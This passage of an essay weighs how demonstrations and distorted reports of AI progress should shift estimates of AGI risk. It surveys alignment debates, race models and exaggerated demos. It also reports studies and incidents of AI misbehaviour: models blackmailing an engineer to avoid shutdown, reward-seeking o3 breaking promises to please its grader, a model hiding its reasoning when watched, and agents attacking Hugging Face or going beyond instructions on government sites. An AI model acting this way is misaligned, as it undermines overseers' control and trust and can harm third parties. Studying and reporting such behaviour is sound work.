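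Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought language models were good news of this type. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, which had long argued that alignment was extremely difficult, partly because of value identification, the problem of specifying which outcomes are good in a form that a machine can use. Yudkowsky had illustrated this problem with a genie who is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out, because the wisher didn't specify that she should survive unhurt.

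GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, rarely makes this kind of mistake. It usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Because it gives these judgements openly when asked, developers could use them to specify goals for other systems. He concluded that at least one part of alignment was easier than MIRI had expected.

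The standard reply is that the genie "knows but doesn't care", meaning that nobody doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and the hard part was always making it act on them. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 didn't settle how to make an AI act on human values, but he quoted talks and papers in which MIRI's researchers had treated understanding those values as hard too. He seems right about this. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues also conceded that they hadn't expected such good language ability to appear before AI could match humans at science in general. The order matters because a system that understands people early can help with alignment while there is still time.

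Barnett went further in a separate post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He found it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do, than that GPT-4 is faking its ethics or predicting human morality without being motivated by it. He acknowledged that this might not hold for systems smarter than humans.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more optimistic still, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Belrose mainly argued that developers can adjust the inside of a neural network directly, while people can influence one another only from outside, through rewards, punishments and persuasion. Developers can also run as many controlled experiments as they like. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that the argument might fail if future developers trained AI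 differently. Belrose denied that the argument depended on AGI resembling a language model.

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, gave the older reply in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Belrose and Pope had argued that human values are easy to learn, and he thought they had confused learning what people want with caring about it. He expected AI systems to acquire motives that matched human wishes in training but diverged from them in new circumstances. As a precedent, he pointed to humans, who evolved desires that led to reproduction and then invented birth control.

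Both sides agreed about how GPT-4 behaved but disagreed about how a system that understood human values and had other motives would have behaved. If it would have behaved the same way, GPT-4's good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either side. Settling the question requires tests in which a system could know what people want and still not do it, and researchers had built some by 2026.

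### Findings from 2026

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that AI models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In a typical example, the model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead because of the goal in its instructions. It evidently understood the relevant value, so Soares's distinction is real.

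In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can close the gap. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. This training matched the best results of the direct method with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on such documents lasted through later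 reinforcement learning.

This supports Barnett's view more strongly than GPT-4's good behaviour did. A model's grasp of human values can be used to improve its behaviour in situations that look nothing like its training, without much data. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios resembling the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone. The blackmail scores alone would not have revealed that, in unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

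Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how developers score its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. During this training, an automatic grader scores each answer, and the model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. Both goals usually lead to the same behavior, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

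The researchers tested how a model's beliefs about its grader affected its honesty. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score.

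These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results describe what reinforcement learning can do before developers try to correct its effects. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. Højmark and colleagues still expect the problem to grow, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and newer models are better at working out how they are being graded. Correcting the problem is hard because a model that seeks the grader's approval can score just as well in training as one that shares its developers' aims.

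Such a model would also do well in a public demonstration of safety. If aligned and reward-seeking models are almost equally likely to behave well while someone is scoring them, their good behaviour barely distinguishes the two. Staged results pose the same problem, but here it can arise without anyone at the company intending it. Newer models make the problem worse. According to Rodriguez, testers found that OpenAI's Astra detected that it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

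Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet and Haiku models, and they warned that the methods might work less well as models become more capable. They also acknowledged that their audits could not rule out situations where Claude would choose on its own to do something catastrophic.

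Some researchers who know this evidence well are still hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) found progress in aligning current models exciting because those models were close to doing human-level alignment research. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. If he is right, a demonstration of research ability is partly good news, since the same ability can make AI safer. Another Anthropic researcher, writing for colleagues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agreed that most current models are fairly well aligned but denied that this settles whether later ones will be.

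Christiano has moved the other way. When he first raised the alarm in September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he counted the loss of human control as a catastrophe even if they didn't.

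Evidence that both terms in the formula had got worse had changed his mind. On speed, he said that AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. On the kind of system that developers were building, he argued that their training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, the pattern that Højmark and colleagues measured.

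He worded the warning more firmly than his estimates, calling any figure a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The warning also draws on much of the same evidence as the experiments, so an observer who has already accounted for those shouldn't count it as a wholly separate finding.

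He did say that pace matters. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and easily as they could, and he hoped it would be much lower because they would not build it that way. But he was thinking of developers who slow down on purpose and use the time to improve security and alignment. If progress slows only because the next idea is hard to find, developers may not use the time that way.

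## Whether distorted information about progress raises risk

Davis called distorted reports "extremely bad news", using an argument from the theory of AI risk. According to that theory, AGI is dangerous because a system with an accurate model of its surroundings can work out which actions will best achieve its goals. An agent with an inaccurate model can't do this, whether the agent is a machine or a group of people. Davis argued that if scientific institutions publish misleading results about AI, human civilisation becomes "dumber", and so worse at not killing itself by accident.

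A commenter objected that civilisation isn't an agent, because nobody can hope for unanimity in a world this big. Davis replied that no one person knows everything that goes into making a pencil, but pencils still get worse if somebody publishes bad chemistry about graphite and the designers of a production line rely on it. This answers the point about unanimity. However, everyone who helps to make a pencil wants it to write, whereas the companies and governments that build AI are often rivals, and rivals can use accurate information about each other in ways that leave them all worse off.

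### What one decision-maker gains from candour

A theorem supports Davis in the case of a single decision-maker. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information where one is a garbled version of the other, meaning that adding random errors to the original would produce it. He proved that nobody can expect to do better with the garbled version than with the original, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they want.

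Staged demonstrations fit this description. In the earlier example, a candid developer showed an impressive result with probability 0.9 if AGI was near and 0.3 if it was far. For a developer who staged results, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.7. Someone could reproduce the second pair from the candid developer's record by deleting about 1% of the demonstrations and adding a fake demonstration in 57.5% of the cases where there was nothing to show.

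Suppose a government has to decide whether to prepare for AGI. Preparing costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 10 units if AGI is near, so the government should prepare when it puts the chance that AGI is near above 30%. With no reports, its estimate stays at 20%, it does nothing, and its expected loss is 2 units. With candid reports, it prepares after a demonstration raises its estimate to 43%, and its expected loss falls to 1.46 units. With reports it knows are staged, its estimate never exceeds 25%, so it never prepares and its expected loss is again 2 units.

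A government that mistakes staged reports for candid ones does even worse. It prepares 75% of the time, usually unnecessarily, and loses 2.35 units on average. It would do better to ignore every announcement. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people know how reliable their information is.

Learning about the staging therefore helps a little, because it cuts the loss from 2.35 units to 2. Davis's bad news is that the reports were distorted, and an observer who knows this is better off than one who doesn't.

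### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Blackwell's result can fail when several parties react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives an influential example, a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

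In the first case, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But its AI also becomes a point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which adds half a point to the overall chance of disaster. Starting from full safety, the gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

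In another case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. It sees little downside to cutting safety, because the extra danger matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The strongest possible team takes every precaution, and a team of average capability accepts a 50% chance of disaster. Because the stronger team always wins, the overall risk is lower, at 33%.

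If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and has set its safety at 0.4. The laggard will cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. Anticipating this, the leader cuts its safety too. It can stop at 0.1, because the laggard could then overtake only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain. A lead of 0.1 therefore produces a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

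Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard and concluded that the teams would be better off not knowing. Their own formulas give a more mixed picture once enmity and µ change. These are the risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 56% |
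| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 42% |

A lower µ means skill matters less and cutting corners matters more. In the last column, even the strongest possible team cuts corners if it doesn't know its rival's capability, and publishing every team's capability makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues noted that this can happen when µ and enmity are both low.

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but it is no longer realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it came close to describing AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 constantly test their own models, but public demonstrations can still change how much they know about one another.

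### The cliff

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a LessWrong post that Nuño Sempere co-wrote, attributes these results to a discontinuity. The team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its margin. A tiny cut in safety can therefore turn certain defeat into certain victory, and almost anyone would accept a tiny extra risk for that.

Without the cliff, a team has to weigh two proportions. It should move resources from safety to capability only if

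(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (share of expected value it loses if the rival wins instead)

Suppose that when a team moves some researchers, the chance that its AI is safe drops from 80% to 76%, a relative fall of 5%. If the move raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, the ratio of the fall to the rise is 2.5. The share of the value that the team would lose if its rival won can't be more than 1, so the move is a mistake however much the team dislikes its rival. If the move raises the chance of winning to 60%, the ratio is 0.25, and the move makes sense for a team that would lose more than a quarter of the value if its rival won. A team may even do best by letting a careful enough rival win.

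One reader concluded that letting teams know more about each other probably does no harm, since nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still do well. Another thought the real problem was that AI development has hundreds of rounds rather than one, and that whoever has the slightly better system in each round gets more money and can hire more people. On that view, an impressive demonstration benefits its developer immediately, whether or not the race ever has a final winner, and developers have a reason to hurry that neither secrecy nor openness would remove.

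### Less decisive races

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the cliff with a slope. They kept capability, safety and enmity, but gave the weaker side some chance of winning:

P(state 1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, again capability minus safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 73% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model goes back to one in which the state with the higher score always wins.

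In this model, revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut safety to get ahead. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the second effect outweighs the first only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because close rivals gain too little from cutting safety, while weak states that can't see their rivals' capabilities keep taking risks.

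The decisiveness of the race to build AGI is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much recent progress in AI looks like the second case. A race could also become more decisive if AI systems took over most AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly. So Davis's argument is probably sound for most of the history of AI, including 2019, and weakest for the period just before AGI, when candour about a close race might do harm.

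The risk of disaster in the model is also higher if the losing side can cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version where both sides run risky tests, and both became less careful because each got less of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to real AI development, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Overestimating a rival

The states in both models are sometimes ignorant of a rival's capability, but they know the range it comes from and believe nothing false. Exaggeration would give them false beliefs, and the simpler race model gives an idea of how bad that could be. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.8 sets its safety at 80%. If the laggard stages a demonstration that convinces the leader the gap is only 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 20%. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 20% to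 80%.

The "missile gap" that Taylor compared to talk of AI rivals followed a similar pattern. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the Americans would conclude that they were too far behind to compete. The Americans did believe they were behind, but they responded by building missiles as fast as they could. When they learned in 1961 that they were ahead, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

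Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. One of them shows that an honest demonstration can also start a race. The Soviet satellite Sputnik did reach orbit in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme until then, but the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

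Hype can also mislead people about the race itself by persuading them that progress is fast and certain, and that cutting corners is therefore worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned about this in 2023, but their example was excitement about language models, which they contrasted with experts' belief that human-level AI was still decades away. That example has held up poorly, because a policymaker who had dismissed the excitement as hype would have been less prepared for what followed. People who underestimate progress are also basing their decisions on false beliefs.

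### Demonstrations as warnings

Rivals share more of an interest in knowing how dangerous AI is than in knowing who is ahead, since a disaster would hurt all of them. A demonstration could warn people and get them to act together. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no demonstration would ever do this.

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when they were coughing. When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of students responded. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm while checking how others react, and everybody else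 is doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thought signs of AGI would always be ambiguous, like the smoke, because somebody can always argue that a result only shows the task was easier than people thought, and this is often true. People disagree about which tasks require real intelligence, and the first impressive tasks a machine manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty they most overestimated. He thought observers learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI from Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion. He took DeepMind's victories at Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he accepted that nobody could prove the sceptics wrong.

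If he was right, Davis's case is weaker in one respect. Information is valuable only if it changes what somebody does, so a society that would not act on an accurate warning loses little when the warning is distorted.

Grace (2021) disagreed with Yudkowsky about how well fire alarms work and how much embarrassment holds people back. *Beyond fire alarms* collects cases of people ignoring real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but she thought it delays their response rather than preventing it. In her view, evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few speak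 out early despite the risk of looking silly, which makes it easier for others to follow.

She also suggested that an alarm helps because it doesn't depend on the judgement of the person who responds to it. Someone who already wants to check for a fire can point to the alarm if anyone laughs. On Grace's account, reliable reports matter a good deal because worried people can point to them, whereas exaggerated reports give everybody else a reason to laugh. Some forecasters lowered their estimates of existential risk after GPT-4 because it had drawn attention to the danger, which fits her view better than Yudkowsky's.

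A reader of her essay replied that if most risks have no alarm, that is a reason for concern, because alarms exist only where somebody has paid to install them.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of a premature alarm. OpenAI announced the language model in February but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, saying that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in May and August. In November, it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

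Many researchers had ridiculed the delay as a publicity stunt. It did attract publicity, since calling the model too dangerous to release made it sound more impressive than saying it wrote fairly good paragraphs. But the lack of misuse doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI had said it was unsure what people would do with the model, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out with little downside. It also gave developers some practice at holding a model back before the stakes were high.

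A false warning may lead people to pay less attention to the next one. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, in which case 10% of its warnings are false, or excitable, in which case 60% are. The listener should think the developer's first warning has a 65% chance of being genuine. If it turns out to be false, the chance that the developer is careful drops from 50% to 14%, and the next warning has only a 47% chance of being genuine. Anyone who acts only on warnings that are more likely than not to be genuine will ignore it. This is a large effect for one mistake, though the listener would lose much less trust in a developer that had presented its warning as a guess.

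### The pauses of 2026

Some warnings have changed what developers do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and brought in new security rules. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold even after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the changes: preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold the company had already set in its own safety framework.

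OpenAI paused training again in September, after agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed in early October.

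These reports described failures that nobody had staged to impress anyone, and they led to action within weeks. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay would not have expected that, but he was right that agreement wouldn't follow. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. In the race models, however, a large and well-known lead allows the leader to be careful.

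The public's information was also incomplete. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times published its story. The pauses are evidence that accurate reports can change decisions, but they were short, and it is too early to tell how much they reduced the risk of anything worse.

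### How large the effect would have to be

In the earlier example, a disappointing demonstration made a late AGI more likely and cut the total risk from 15% to 13%. If the observer also concludes that distorted reports make society handle AI worse, and so adds two percentage points to the risk for each possible AGI arrival date, the total returns to 15%.

The two points have to come entirely from what the observer has just learned. Suppose that distorted reports add four points to the risk at each date, compared with candid ones. An observer who thought distortion was 50% likely, and now thinks it 90% likely, should add 1.6 points, for a total of 14.6%. An observer who was already 90% sure could add at most 0.4 points, by becoming certain, and their total would still fall to 13.4%.

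## What audits and field studies of demonstrations have found

How much a newly exposed exaggeration should change an observer's view depends on how much exaggeration they already expected. Past cases give some idea of how much to expect. They also show that public information can make AI look weaker than it is.

### Exaggerated results

On 6 December 2023, Google released a video of its new model, Gemini, in which the AI appeared to respond in real time to a person's speech and to live video. Google admitted in a note under the video that it had cut out delays and shortened the answers. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, found a bigger problem when looking into how Google had made the video. According to Android Authority, Google's staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. Deseret News (2023) reported Olson's finding on 8 December.

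On the day the video came out, a Google blog post explained how it was made, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Oriol Vinyals, who had led the AlphaStar paper and now co-led Gemini, pointed critics to that post. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes another Google executive calling the video "completely real" apart from the cuts. Gemini had produced the answers, but it hadn't followed speech or movement, the abilities that made the video impressive. The blog post was written for programmers and did little to inform the 1.6 million people who had watched the video by the time the BBC wrote about it. This is close to what Davis described, since Google could defend each part of a demonstration that was misleading as a whole.

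Selective testing is harder to spot. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

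Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores probably reflects luck as well as quality. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several of their own models on the real site and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't allow for the missing results, as Milgrom's buyers do for what a seller leaves out, because they didn't know that anything was missing. The private tests didn't appear in the public rankings, and a team of researchers had to collect data from the site to uncover them.

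A claim about mathematics was refuted much faster. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, soon replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post within days.

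Finding those papers was useful, but it takes a different ability from solving the problems. Anyone who had believed Weil's claim therefore had good reason to return to their earlier estimate of how close AGI was. But anyone who decided that AI was nowhere near doing original mathematics would have been badly wrong within about a year.

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, published the same week, that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google didn't report how many attempts it took to write. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, after which staff added safeguards and reran the task. Toy operating systems are a common student project, so the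 agents might also have copied existing code. Nobody outside Google could check, because the company released neither the code nor the logs.

Rabanser and colleagues still concluded that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected that this didn't follow, since, according to the same critique, nobody knew how often the agents got stuck. The objection is fair for Google's experiment. The announcement might be accurate in every respect that matters, but Google didn't supply the information needed to tell a capable system from a well-prepared one.

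### Proofs that a computer has checked

The mathematical results of 2026 removed one kind of doubt. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write definitions and arguments precisely enough for a computer to check.

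Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the author or read all 17 million lines. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both it and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

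A company can't stage a proof that passes these checks the way it can stage a video. The Erdős mistake is also impossible here, because there was no forgotten paper with a solution for Claude to find. A company with a weak system could make a flattering video much more easily than it could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

But the checker tests only the proof, not how it was found. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That early guidance might have been a few routine suggestions or the central idea, and the Lean file would look the same either way. In October, one of Anthropic's models found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. Anthropic reported that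 the model had no human input. This makes the result stronger evidence of what AI can do alone, but readers can't confirm the lack of human input from the mathematics and have to rely on Anthropic's account.

Checking that results are correct also doesn't remove selection bias. Suppose a laboratory sets a model to work on 300 famous problems and it solves six. All six proofs are correct and newsworthy, but an observer who hears only about the successes might expect the model to solve most problems it is given, when its actual success rate is 2%. The failures would also be informative for forecasting AGI.

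How far the ability carries over to other work is even less certain. A proof checker shows immediately and reliably whether each attempt is correct, so a model can make a huge number of attempts, in training or on a single problem, and keep what works. Few jobs offer such fast, reliable feedback. The Riemann proof is therefore overwhelming evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about tasks where answers are hard to check.

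### Models the public hasn't seen

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell, so people who judge AI by the products on sale tend to underestimate it. The model behind the 3-SAT algorithm was internal, as was the OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December 2026. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both said they were withholding their methods.

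For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, got an unusually close look at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

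The unreleased models affected the trend as well as the current level. Mowshowitz explains that including them defeats an argument a sceptic could make from public models alone, that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to about 1.9 with newer internal models.

The report surprised several well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because employees of leading labs had been saying for some time that their private information was alarming. In this case, automatically dismissing those statements as marketing would have been a bigger mistake than believing them.

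Readers of METR's report can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose where the redactions mattered. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report is much better than an unsupported statement by the company, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and the experts who saw all the evidence were still uncertain.

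When a company exaggerates what its model can do, the two readings of Davis's question point in opposite directions on risk. When a company turns out to have been holding back a stronger model, both point towards higher risk, because AGI is closer than it looked and the public was poorly informed. The main exception is a close race, where rivals might cut more corners if they could see each other's progress.

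### Programmers with and without AI

Demonstrations usually show a system doing a task somebody chose for it, while field studies look at what happens when people use AI in their ordinary work. The best known field study is a trial by METR, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For almost every task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

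The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had saved them 20%. Yet their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate. Outside experts overestimated the benefit of AI even more. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, although both groups had a detailed description of the trial and stood to earn money for accurate predictions.

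Screen recordings showed the developers spending less of their time writing code and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues investigated 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They said that AI might well help people who were starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%.

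The trial is good evidence that even the people using a tool can be wrong about whether it helps. But the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is poor evidence about AI in late 2026. METR tried to update it but had trouble because the tools had become so popular.

The second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they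 avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

Developers who keep their most AI-friendly tasks out of a trial make AI look worse than it is, which is the reverse of the selective reporting that occurs when a company publishes only its best five runs. Nobody in the trial intended to mislead anyone, and METR discovered the problem by asking participants about it. The 19% slowdown is an accurate result from a careful study, but readers who remember only that figure have a badly outdated picture.

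METR's next attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave everyone the same task, so participants could not withhold any tasks. (Uplift is the improvement in people's performance from access to an AI system.) In this pilot study from November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the stronger Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that one model was much more useful than the other, but it had no group working without AI, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

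### More code, and not much more software

Even if AI makes each programmer faster, a company may not finish much more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They did, at least as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). By the end, AI was writing about 90% of these. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved many more changes without comment.

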